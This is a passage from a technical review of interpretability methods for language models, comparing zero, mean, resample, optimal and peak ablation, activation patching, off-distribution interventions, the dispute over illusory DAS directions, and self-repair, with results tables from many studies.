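The percentages compare each method with the optimum, not with the other methods. Dividing 33.0 by 11.1 doesn't show that zeroing typically does three times the damage of mean ablation, because the two medians may come from different components. The average gaps can be compared directly. Zero ablation's is 44 per cent larger than mean ablation's, and resample ablation's is 38 per cent larger. All three are between 11 and 17 times the optimal gap.

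The median and average results for counterfactual patching also differ. Its gap is close to the optimal one for the median component, but its average gap is more than eight times the optimal average. Nearly all of that excess must come from the half of the components with the lower ratios. Those may well be the components that matter most on IOI, where a wrong name hurts the model's predictions.

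Li and Janson consider counterfactual patching the best earlier measure of deletion, because the donor prompt shares most of its words with the original. They therefore count the correlation of 0.907 in favour of optimal ablation. But they argue that spoofing inflates counterfactual patching's estimates. The correlation shows that the two methods order components similarly, which is weaker evidence than a match with a known right answer.

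Errors in code can cause larger disagreements than any of these. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared two ways of programming zero ablation, one before the output matrix mixes the heads and one after. On a copying task, the effects they gave had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

### Whether the excess is all spoofing

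Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes all the damage an ablation does beyond the optimum. They reason that every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input, so the extra damage can't come from deletion. This follows from their definitions, but it means that spoofing covers more than false information about the input.

The worked example, in which the component outputs $10 + s$ and the rest of the network contributes $3s - 10$, shows a weakness in the definition. If the logit difference determines the probabilities of the two answers in the usual way, the average losses are as follows.

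| Value in the component's place | Average KL loss |
|---|---|
| the average, 10, which is also the optimal constant | 0.012 |
| the output on a random input | 0.036 |
| zero | 3.46 |

Resampling does three times as much damage as substituting the average because half of the donors supply the wrong label, which is spoofing in the ordinary sense. Zeroing does almost 300 times as much damage as substituting the average. On Li and Janson's account nearly all of that is spoofing too, but the experimenter has only removed a constant that the component supplied and the rest of the network relies on. One can describe the same arithmetic as inserting 10 units of false evidence for the label $-1$ or as removing that constant.

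The choice of description determines whether the fixed term counts as part of what the component does. Optimal ablation always restores this term, so it suits claims about input-specific information, but not the claim that the network needs the component at all. Nor does it suit an engineer who wants to delete a head and leave nothing in its place.

Li and Janson point out that dropout, a training method that sets random parts of a network to zero, could make zero a neutral value that the network processes as "no information". Zero ablation would then be more accurate, but it would measure a different and probably less interpretable model, because dropout also encourages spreading each task over many components.

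A second difficulty is that the constant is fitted to the task. A constant fitted to IOI sentences, like an average over them, can preserve the signal that some name has occurred twice. It might also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think it is small for complex tasks, since unused mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small give some reason to doubt this argument.

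Researchers sometimes spoof a component on purpose. To test whether a head passes later layers the name to avoid, a researcher can send the wrong name and see whether the answer changes. In Li and Janson's two-input classifier, the loss of 0.69 after deletion shows that the classifier needed the component, but only the infinite loss after the exchange shows that the classifier's output follows whatever the component supplies. Replacing the component's output with a constant can't show this, because the constant is the same for every input.

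The method also can't show disagreements about the sign of a component's effect, like the one over the head in Gemma-2-2B, whatever replacement value it uses. Its loss function is KL divergence from the original predictions, which is never negative, so ablating a name mover and ablating a negative name mover both count as damage.

Optimal ablation is therefore the correct method for Li and Janson's question, which is how little damage replacing a component with a constant can do. A large optimal gap is strong evidence that the component's variation matters, since even the best constant couldn't replace it well. A small gap shows that some constant is good enough on these prompts, but not that the other methods measured nothing real. Li and Janson say that there may be no rigorous way to single out one measure of importance as canonical.

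### Optimal ablation on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested optimal constants on the practical task of finding the connections between components that make up a circuit, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They scored each connection with edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a value by the gradient of the output to estimate the effect of replacing that value. The replacement was either the value from a counterfactual prompt, the mean, or an optimal constant.

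They then kept the top-scoring connections, overwrote the rest with counterfactual values, and measured how far the resulting logit difference was from the full model's at a range of circuit sizes. The best possible result is 0, and random circuits got about 0.7. For another model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, they measured how well the scores separated the circuit's true connections from the others. On this measure, a perfect result is 1 and a random ordering should get about 0.5.

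| Values used to score connections | GPT-2 small, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual values did best in the first three tests, by a wide margin in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits. On the known circuit, where the evaluation didn't depend on any replacement value, the order reversed. This is weak evidence against counterfactual values, since it comes from one specially trained model, and a refined version of the scoring method reached 0.81 using counterfactual values.

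Optimal constants clearly outperformed the mean only on the multiple-choice task. However, the benchmark didn't test Li and Janson's full procedure, which fits the constants and chooses the circuit together. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants first and then used them to score connections. How the replacement value affects the evaluation of a whole circuit is a larger problem with its own literature.

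### Noise or a different word

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noising with symmetric token replacement, which corrupts a prompt by swapping its key tokens for related ones of the same length. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, at the last token of the subject. Under noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. Under token replacement, that peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. Zhang and Nanda don't say that the noise result is false. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

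On IOI, they corrupted the second mention of the subject ("John") and restored one head at a time over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct name, token replacement detected one of three name movers, three of four S-inhibition heads and neither duplicate-token head. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but each method detected far fewer heads than the circuit contains.

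Some of the mismatch comes from the metric. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the correct name, noise revealed both negative name movers, but token replacement revealed only one. The probability averaged just 0.03 after token replacement, compared with 0.13 after noise, which left little room for a harmful head to lower it further. When they measured the logit difference instead, both corruptions revealed both heads.

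Other differences seem to come from the noise itself. Under noise, head 10 in the first layer appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling the repeated name. This head reads the noised token directly, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely vanished. Zhang and Nanda also found that the name movers' average attention to "Mary" fell from 0.58 on clean prompts to 0.26 under noise, where their attention to "John" was 0.21.

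Zhang and Nanda interpret this even split as a sign that noise disrupts the name movers. Deletion could equally well produce it, since a model without information about which name was repeated would favor neither. Their next experiment is more convincing. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do, recovered all of the lost logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04) but only half after noise (0.49). Other damage from the noise must therefore still have reached the output. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and whether such unnatural internal states distort results in general is a separate question.

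Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results with noise depend heavily on its strength, and that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than usual. Token replacement also requires choosing which word to replace. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every technique found all three name mover heads. For those heads, the choice of word mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement.

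### The most common value

A component may rarely produce its average output. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. They suppose that a neuron has a default value when its input contains nothing relevant, and that a replacement does more harm the further it is from that default.

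They tested the idea on "attention neurons", the separate entries of an attention head's output before the output matrix. They removed random sets of these neurons in steps of 10 per cent and measured how often the model's first choice was correct. The models included the language models Mistral 7B and RoBERTa, and the image classifier ViT. The last column gives results for their least harmful resampling variant.

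| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, half removed | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa, half removed | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT, half removed | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| RoBERTa, 90% removed | 73.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

In the language models, peak ablation usually did the least damage, but in RoBERTa with 90 per cent of the neurons removed, it did the most damage of the three constants. In ViT, all three gave the same result within the margin of error. Most of the neurons had values centred on zero, so the constants were often close together.

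The resampling figures overstate how harmful resample ablation is, because Pochinkov and colleagues took their donor values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, not from other natural inputs. They also removed neurons in bulk, so their results provide little evidence about any single component. The results do show that no simple rule reliably finds the least harmful constant. Li and Janson's proof implies that a jointly fitted set of constants would do no worse than any of the three on their measure of loss.

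### Where the methods agree

Several studies have repeated their experiments with a second ablation method and reached the same conclusion. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they ablated the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest estimated importance and tested the model on the other tasks.

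In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they did this with three replacement values. Each cell gives two average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains.

| Neurons from | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6, 0.4 | 6.2, 0.6 | 8.5, 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9, 2.7 | 8.0, 0.6 | 6.2, 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9, 3.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 3.7, 0.6 |
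| Social reasoning | 5.6, 1.5 | 1.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 |

Under every method, the neurons mattered more to their own domain than to the others, but the size of the effect depended on the method. For physical reasoning, the drop within the domain was about eight times as large under counterfactual patching as under mean ablation. Zeroing did more damage than mean ablation for language and physical reasoning, and less for the other two domains. Han and colleagues attribute the large counterfactual drops to values that push the model towards the wrong answer, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The way they selected neurons may also have contributed, because their estimate of importance approximates the effect of counterfactual patching and so favours neurons on which that method has a large effect.

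The other cases of agreement also concern groups of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani zeroed circuits for six tasks in five models. Zeroing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance on that task about as much as zeroing another task's circuit, whereas circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Both results held under mean ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the two drops are indistinguishable. Zeroing five random heads lowered the score by only about 6 points.

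These conclusions are mostly comparisons of one task with another, or of chosen components with random ones. A replacement value that lowers all the scores by a few points can change both sides of a comparison without changing its direction. Large effects survive a change of method for the same reason, and this can be true of a single component too, such as the first MLP block in Guo and colleagues' factual recall test. But comparisons between groups don't always survive. In Park and colleagues' pilot, mean ablation barely separated two sets of attention heads.

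Zero and mean ablation can also agree simply because the mean is close to zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the 1 per cent of residual-stream entries that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. They ablated these entries and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. In five of the models, the drops in this rate under zero and mean ablation correlated across the phenomena at 0.988 to 0.999. The mean in those five was within about 0.0001 of zero, so both methods inserted practically the same value. The correlation was lower in Gemma-3-4B, at 0.766, and in GPT-2 XL, where means often differ from zero, at 0.541.

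This is even less surprising given how they describe the mean. They averaged over all units in all layers, which, taken literally, gives one number for the whole model instead of a separate mean for each entry. Positive and negative entries would largely cancel in that average. A separate mean for each entry would have been a more demanding test.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that their main finding, larger accuracy drops for the chosen entries than for random ones, held under both methods. Zeroing lowered accuracy by 7.61 per cent for the chosen entries and 1.68 per cent for random ones, while mean ablation lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82 per cent. The gap was about 6 points with zeroing and 2 with mean ablation, mostly because mean ablation caused a larger drop for random entries.

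## When the replacement puts the network in a state it never reaches

An ablation can also change the output by producing an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no natural input produces. Training fits the later layers only to states that natural inputs produce, so their response to any other state may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Researchers usually raise this objection against zero ablation, but mean ablation, resampling and patching can also produce such states, many of which do no harm.

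### How a replacement leaves the natural range

In the worked example, the component outputs 11 when the rest of the network contributes −7, and 9 when the rest contributes −13. It never outputs zero or its average, 10. Resampling can replace the 11 with a 9, which the component does output, but no input produces 9 together with −7. So the only replacement that leaves the network in a state that some input produces is a resampled value that happens to match the original. This doesn't distort the results in the example, because the example only adds numbers, but real networks also contain thresholds.

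Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a small circuit where this can happen. An activation of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input exceeds a threshold. If the units' outputs add up to more than zero, the circuit assigns the input to class A. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. The average of the two activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its total, calculated here from the paper's weights, is 0. Mean ablation over class A would therefore stop the circuit from assigning an input to class A, even though the circuit assigns every input in the average to that class. An experimenter might conclude that the classification depends on which of the two patterns is present, when either one is enough.

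The same paper has an example in which a swapped-in value contradicts the rest of the run. The output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4),$$

and on natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and the decision rests on $h_3$ and $h_4$. One input gives the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) and $y = 1$. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second input into the first gives $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, which is exactly the second input's answer. The patch looks like proof that $h_2$ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but the example shows that a replacement can be natural in itself and still create an unnatural state. (Spoofing is a separate problem, since false information can arrive in a perfectly ordinary state.)

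They also prove that patching must sometimes leave the natural range. Suppose that the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$, and that a patch takes the first coordinate from one point and the second from another. If the points lie at distances $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from the centre, the patched point lies at $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r.$$

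This is well outside the disc. The general version of the proof shows that patching always stays inside a set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The outputs of a network's components depend on the same input, so they are unlikely to meet it.

The proof shows that some patches land outside the disc, but not how many. If an experimenter draws both points uniformly from the disc, about 9 per cent of patches land outside it, according to a calculation made for this report.

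To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations in language models under three interventions. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds it from a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction or a larger subspace of activation space and swaps only the part of the activation that lies in it. They measured how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. Under all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They add that this doesn't invalidate the methods.

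### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether a departure from natural activations matters depends on what the later layers do with it. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the departure $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

Nothing downstream changes, however far $v$ moves the activation from its natural range. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They extend the idea to any later computation that the divergence doesn't affect, such as one that depends only on a number's sign when the patch has changed only its size.

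Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the kind under study but affects the output when active. In the three-unit circuit, for example, class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), with a total of 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the first of these gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the circuit assigns to class A, as the experimenter intended. But the only active unit is the third, which is inactive on every natural input, so the experiment produces the intended result through a mechanism that the circuit never uses on natural inputs.

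Grant and colleagues suggest a check that moves the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. The network then stops classifying the input as class A, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused that classification. The check isn't reliable in this circuit because the nearest point is the average of the two class A activations, and its total is 0, so the classification would disappear whatever had caused it. It also disappears for the other class B input, which the patch moves to class A through the first unit, an ordinary part of the class A mechanism.

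An unnatural state can also look harmless because the experimenter has tested too few contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, to the circuit, along with a number that the context supplies. When that number is 0.5, the patched input gets the answer A, as expected. At 0.9 it gets C, although no natural input would get C at that value.

How much harm a departure does also depends on the claim. A departure that the matrix $W$ maps to zero does no harm to a claim about what the layer outputs. It can mislead someone who wants to know how much each number in $h$ contributes, because the individual products change even though their sum doesn't. A researcher may even introduce such a departure on purpose, to check that it has no effect on the network. And for someone who only wants to control the model's behaviour, a hidden pathway may work as well as the usual one.

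### The dispute over dormant pathways

In the best-known case, an MLP block seems irrelevant when researchers patch all of it but important when they patch one direction inside it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the effect with a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value doesn't affect the output, and the third carries $x$ to it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

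Suppose an experimenter runs the network on $x'$ and copies into the run on $x$ only the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction midway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden state becomes

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The direction appears to carry the input. In fact the patch has used the variation in $h_1$, which nothing reads, to switch on $h_2$, which no input switches on.

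Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small by studying how the model represents which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. They used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP block and one in the residual stream just after it, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite order. In the table, a shift of 100 per cent means the patch removes the whole logit difference on average, and a negative shift means it helps the model give the right name. The "part read downstream" is what remains of a direction after removing everything that has no effect on the next step.

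| What the patch replaces | Shift in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction read downstream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction read downstream | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's computation and that the MLP direction is an illusion. The MLP block might instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, but they find this less likely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the direction doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. The block's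 output matrix ignores at least 2,304 of its 3,072 input dimensions, so activations can vary in many ways without changing the block's output. They therefore expect illusory directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method ought to find. They also consider a search to have failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2 per cent of answers, and point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with this much influence would together flip the answer. The size of the effect supports their argument here, since a 47 per cent fall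 in the logit difference cuts the usual odds in favour of the right name from about 35 to 1 to less than 7 to 1.

In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues also object that a direction trained this way may only have learned to return one answer. This objection doesn't affect the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

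The most technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects a direction that both sides accept. In the toy network, the direction of $h_3$ is plainly faithful. The part of it that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector moves the output only 20 per cent of the way from $x$ to $x'$. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, when in fact it removes it. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and the output changes by

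$$\frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{5}} \times \sqrt{5} = x' - x,$$

which is the full effect. The illusory direction gives the same result, because the toy network has one output and so reads only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction would even score better than the faithful one, at 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in the toy network, though not for the reason they give. The MLP block in GPT-2 small has an output matrix that reads 768 dimensions, so the test can separate directions there.

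### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, assess learned directions without deciding what counts as an illusion. They compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. By this reasoning, the rest of the MLP activation in the IOI experiment must contribute about −55 per cent. Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues treat as a success, has an effect 17 points larger than that of the whole state.

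Such excesses are common. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at 18,221 places in six small language models, and at 16,489 of them patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the change caused by switching the entire input.

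Much of the excess comes from how researchers train DAS. Under the usual objective, a direction keeps scoring better the further it moves the output. At the last state before the output, where patching the whole state is equivalent to switching the input, DAS with this objective overshot by a median factor of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the true effect, the median error was 3 per cent.

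The directions are thus real features of the geometry, as Wu and colleagues maintain. But as Makelov and colleagues warned, a large effect from patching a learned direction isn't evidence that the network uses that direction on natural inputs. When patching the whole component and patching a learned part of it give different results, the first thing to suspect is the objective used to select the part.

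### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

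The planted units take the input to a later MLP block and activate only when a particular weighted sum exceeds its highest value on any of the benchmark prompts, so they do not change the model's behaviour on those prompts. Some act through new units, and others push existing neurons outside their usual range. In the hardest version, the pathway acts through 128 existing neurons that each stay within their natural range, and only their combination is unnatural.

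Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, mostly patches of the whole state, additions of average differences, and several forms of DAS. After each success, they could switch off the planted pathway. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They then asked which measurements could identify these cases without access to the switch. An obvious candidate is the distance between the patched activation and the nearest natural one. For their own test, they recorded the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token over natural runs that end in the same answer. They repeated the intervention with the neurons clamped to those ranges and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. In a variant, they first moved the later activations towards natural combinations.

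The table gives the range of AUROC scores across models and tasks, for successful interventions only. AUROC is the probability that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen success that used the wrong mechanism above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measurement | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
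| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after moving towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance did worse than chance in every model, with scores between 0.21 and 0.46, because interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. A second distance measure, which allows for the local shape of the natural activations, scored in the same range. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change tip the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance was more informative when failed interventions were included, with scores from 0.53 to 0.84. A large distance is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a successful patch can have a small distance and still work through the wrong mechanism.

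The high scores for clamping should be discounted somewhat, because clamping new units that are silent on natural inputs is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. When only the combination of activations was unnatural, clamping scored 0.94 on verb agreement in GPT-2 small but 0.54 on gender in the same model and 0.39 on gender in Qwen2.5-7B. First moving the activations towards natural combinations raised the scores on both tasks in the two Pythia models to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the score on gender in Qwen2.5-7B was still only 0.48.

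DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. On the gender task, when single neurons left their range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes got most of their effect from the pathway. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen were able to cut this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent by penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training. Grant and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, pulling the patched activation itself towards natural ones. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. But distance identified the planted pathways poorly, so penalising unnatural downstream activity looks like the better remedy.

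### Unmodified models

To estimate how often such pathways affect results in real networks, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same models without planted pathways. They counted a successful intervention as suspect if clamping removed more than the model's typical margin between the two answers. For whole-state patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspect in any model and task, and none were suspect in Qwen2.5-7B.

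The exceptions came from a version of DAS that Liu and Chen prevented from using the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions in which natural activations vary most. With one such direction of variation excluded, none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B was suspect. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on gender were suspect. All of these suspect cases occurred at the last token in layer 20, where whole-state patches produced none. They involved neurons that are active on natural inputs but that the patch drove beyond their usual range.

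Liu and Chen call these only candidates, since they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway. Clamping can also make later layers compensate, which would distort the estimate of how much the answer depended on unusual activity. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination was unnatural. The low rates elsewhere therefore show that ordinary patches on these tasks rarely succeed by driving individual MLP neurons out of range, but the patches could still depend on unnatural combinations, or on attention, which the test doesn't cover.

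### "Zero is off-distribution, so ignore it"

Zero was an ordinary value for most of the neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues ablated, so a common reason for dismissing zero-ablation results, that the component never outputs zero, is sometimes false. Where it is true, switching to the mean doesn't necessarily help, as the three-unit circuit shows. A resampled value has at least occurred in the component before, but it may be inconsistent with the activations around it.

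A state far outside the natural range invalidates a result only if the later layers react to how unusual it is and the claim assumes they don't. If the claim is only that the network needs the component, a breakdown supports it even when the later layers can't process the altered state, because anyone who deletes the component will get the same breakdown. If the claim is about input-specific information, the unnatural state is another possible explanation for the result that zero ablation alone can't rule out.

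The objection is also much weaker when zeroing a component has no effect. An unnatural state is a plausible explanation for a drop in performance, but a less plausible one for unchanged performance, unless other components compensate. This result therefore deserves more weight than the objection implies, at least for the contexts tested.

Grant, Makelov, Liu and Chen, and Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches and learned interventions, so applying the findings to zero and mean ablation is an inference. The low rates in unmodified models may not carry over. A patch succeeds only if it moves the output to one particular answer, so a hidden pathway has to push the output toward that answer to produce a false success. An ablation counts as harmful if it makes the output worse in any way, and many more kinds of disturbance can do that.

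An experimenter could adapt the clamping test to check whether the unnatural state causes the damage, by zeroing a component, holding the later neurons within the ranges they have on natural inputs, and measuring how much of the lost performance returns. This would be more direct than Guo and colleagues' flag for an index above 1, which depends only on how much the output changes. If most of the performance returned, the unnatural state would be the likely cause, but a small recovery would not rule out unnatural combinations of neuron activations.

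## When other components make up for the loss

Ablating a component the network normally relies on can change almost nothing, because later components can change their own output and offset the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a clear case on IOI. They zeroed the three name movers, the heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the output, and recorded how much each group of heads wrote directly into the logit difference before and after.

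| | Intact model | Name movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers supply most of the answer, yet removing them lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, about a ninth. The backups look just as dispensable, since zeroing all eight lowers it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30. Ablating either group alone underestimates its contribution because the other group is still there.

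Gong and colleagues describe this as a hand-off to the backups, but the other 133 heads changed slightly more (by 1.17, compared with 1.11 for the backups). Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, which lower the logit difference in the intact model. Some of the repair may therefore come from heads that lower the logit difference less than they do in the intact model.

Both kinds of change appeared in the earliest studies. In 2022, Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages. Other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying, and the negative name movers weakened. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar behaviour on factual prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. When they replaced the output of whole layers with values from other prompts for the same task, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Part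 of the effect came from late MLP blocks that normally erase some of the earlier layers' support for the leading token.

McDougall and colleagues then explained that one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, performs copy suppression, meaning that it lowers the score of a token the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress and the logit difference partly recovers.

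### Measuring the repair

These studies used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) used ordinary training text to look for the effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablating one head at a time in several model families. They used resample ablation, replacing each head's output with values from unrelated passages.

Their measure depends on a head's direct effect. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so once the scale of the last normalisation is fixed, the logit of the correct next token is also a sum with one term for each component. A head's direct effect is its own term. If no later component reacted to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. Rushing and Nanda count any difference as repair:

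$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE.$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by 0.2. If the ablation replaces the head's output with its value from an unrelated passage, the new value usually has a direct effect near zero, so $\Delta DE$ is about −0.5. The repair is then about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later computation made up for about 60 per cent of the loss.

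This figure is a net result. Later components may also use information that the head supplies, and ablating the head then makes them perform worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it cancels some of the repair. The figure can therefore be zero even when some later components did compensate.

Rushing and Nanda found that, on a million tokens of text, ablating many heads in Pythia-1B did less damage than the heads' direct effects would suggest. Later layers in other models showed the same pattern. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a large direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was ablated. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

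### Repair without a repairer

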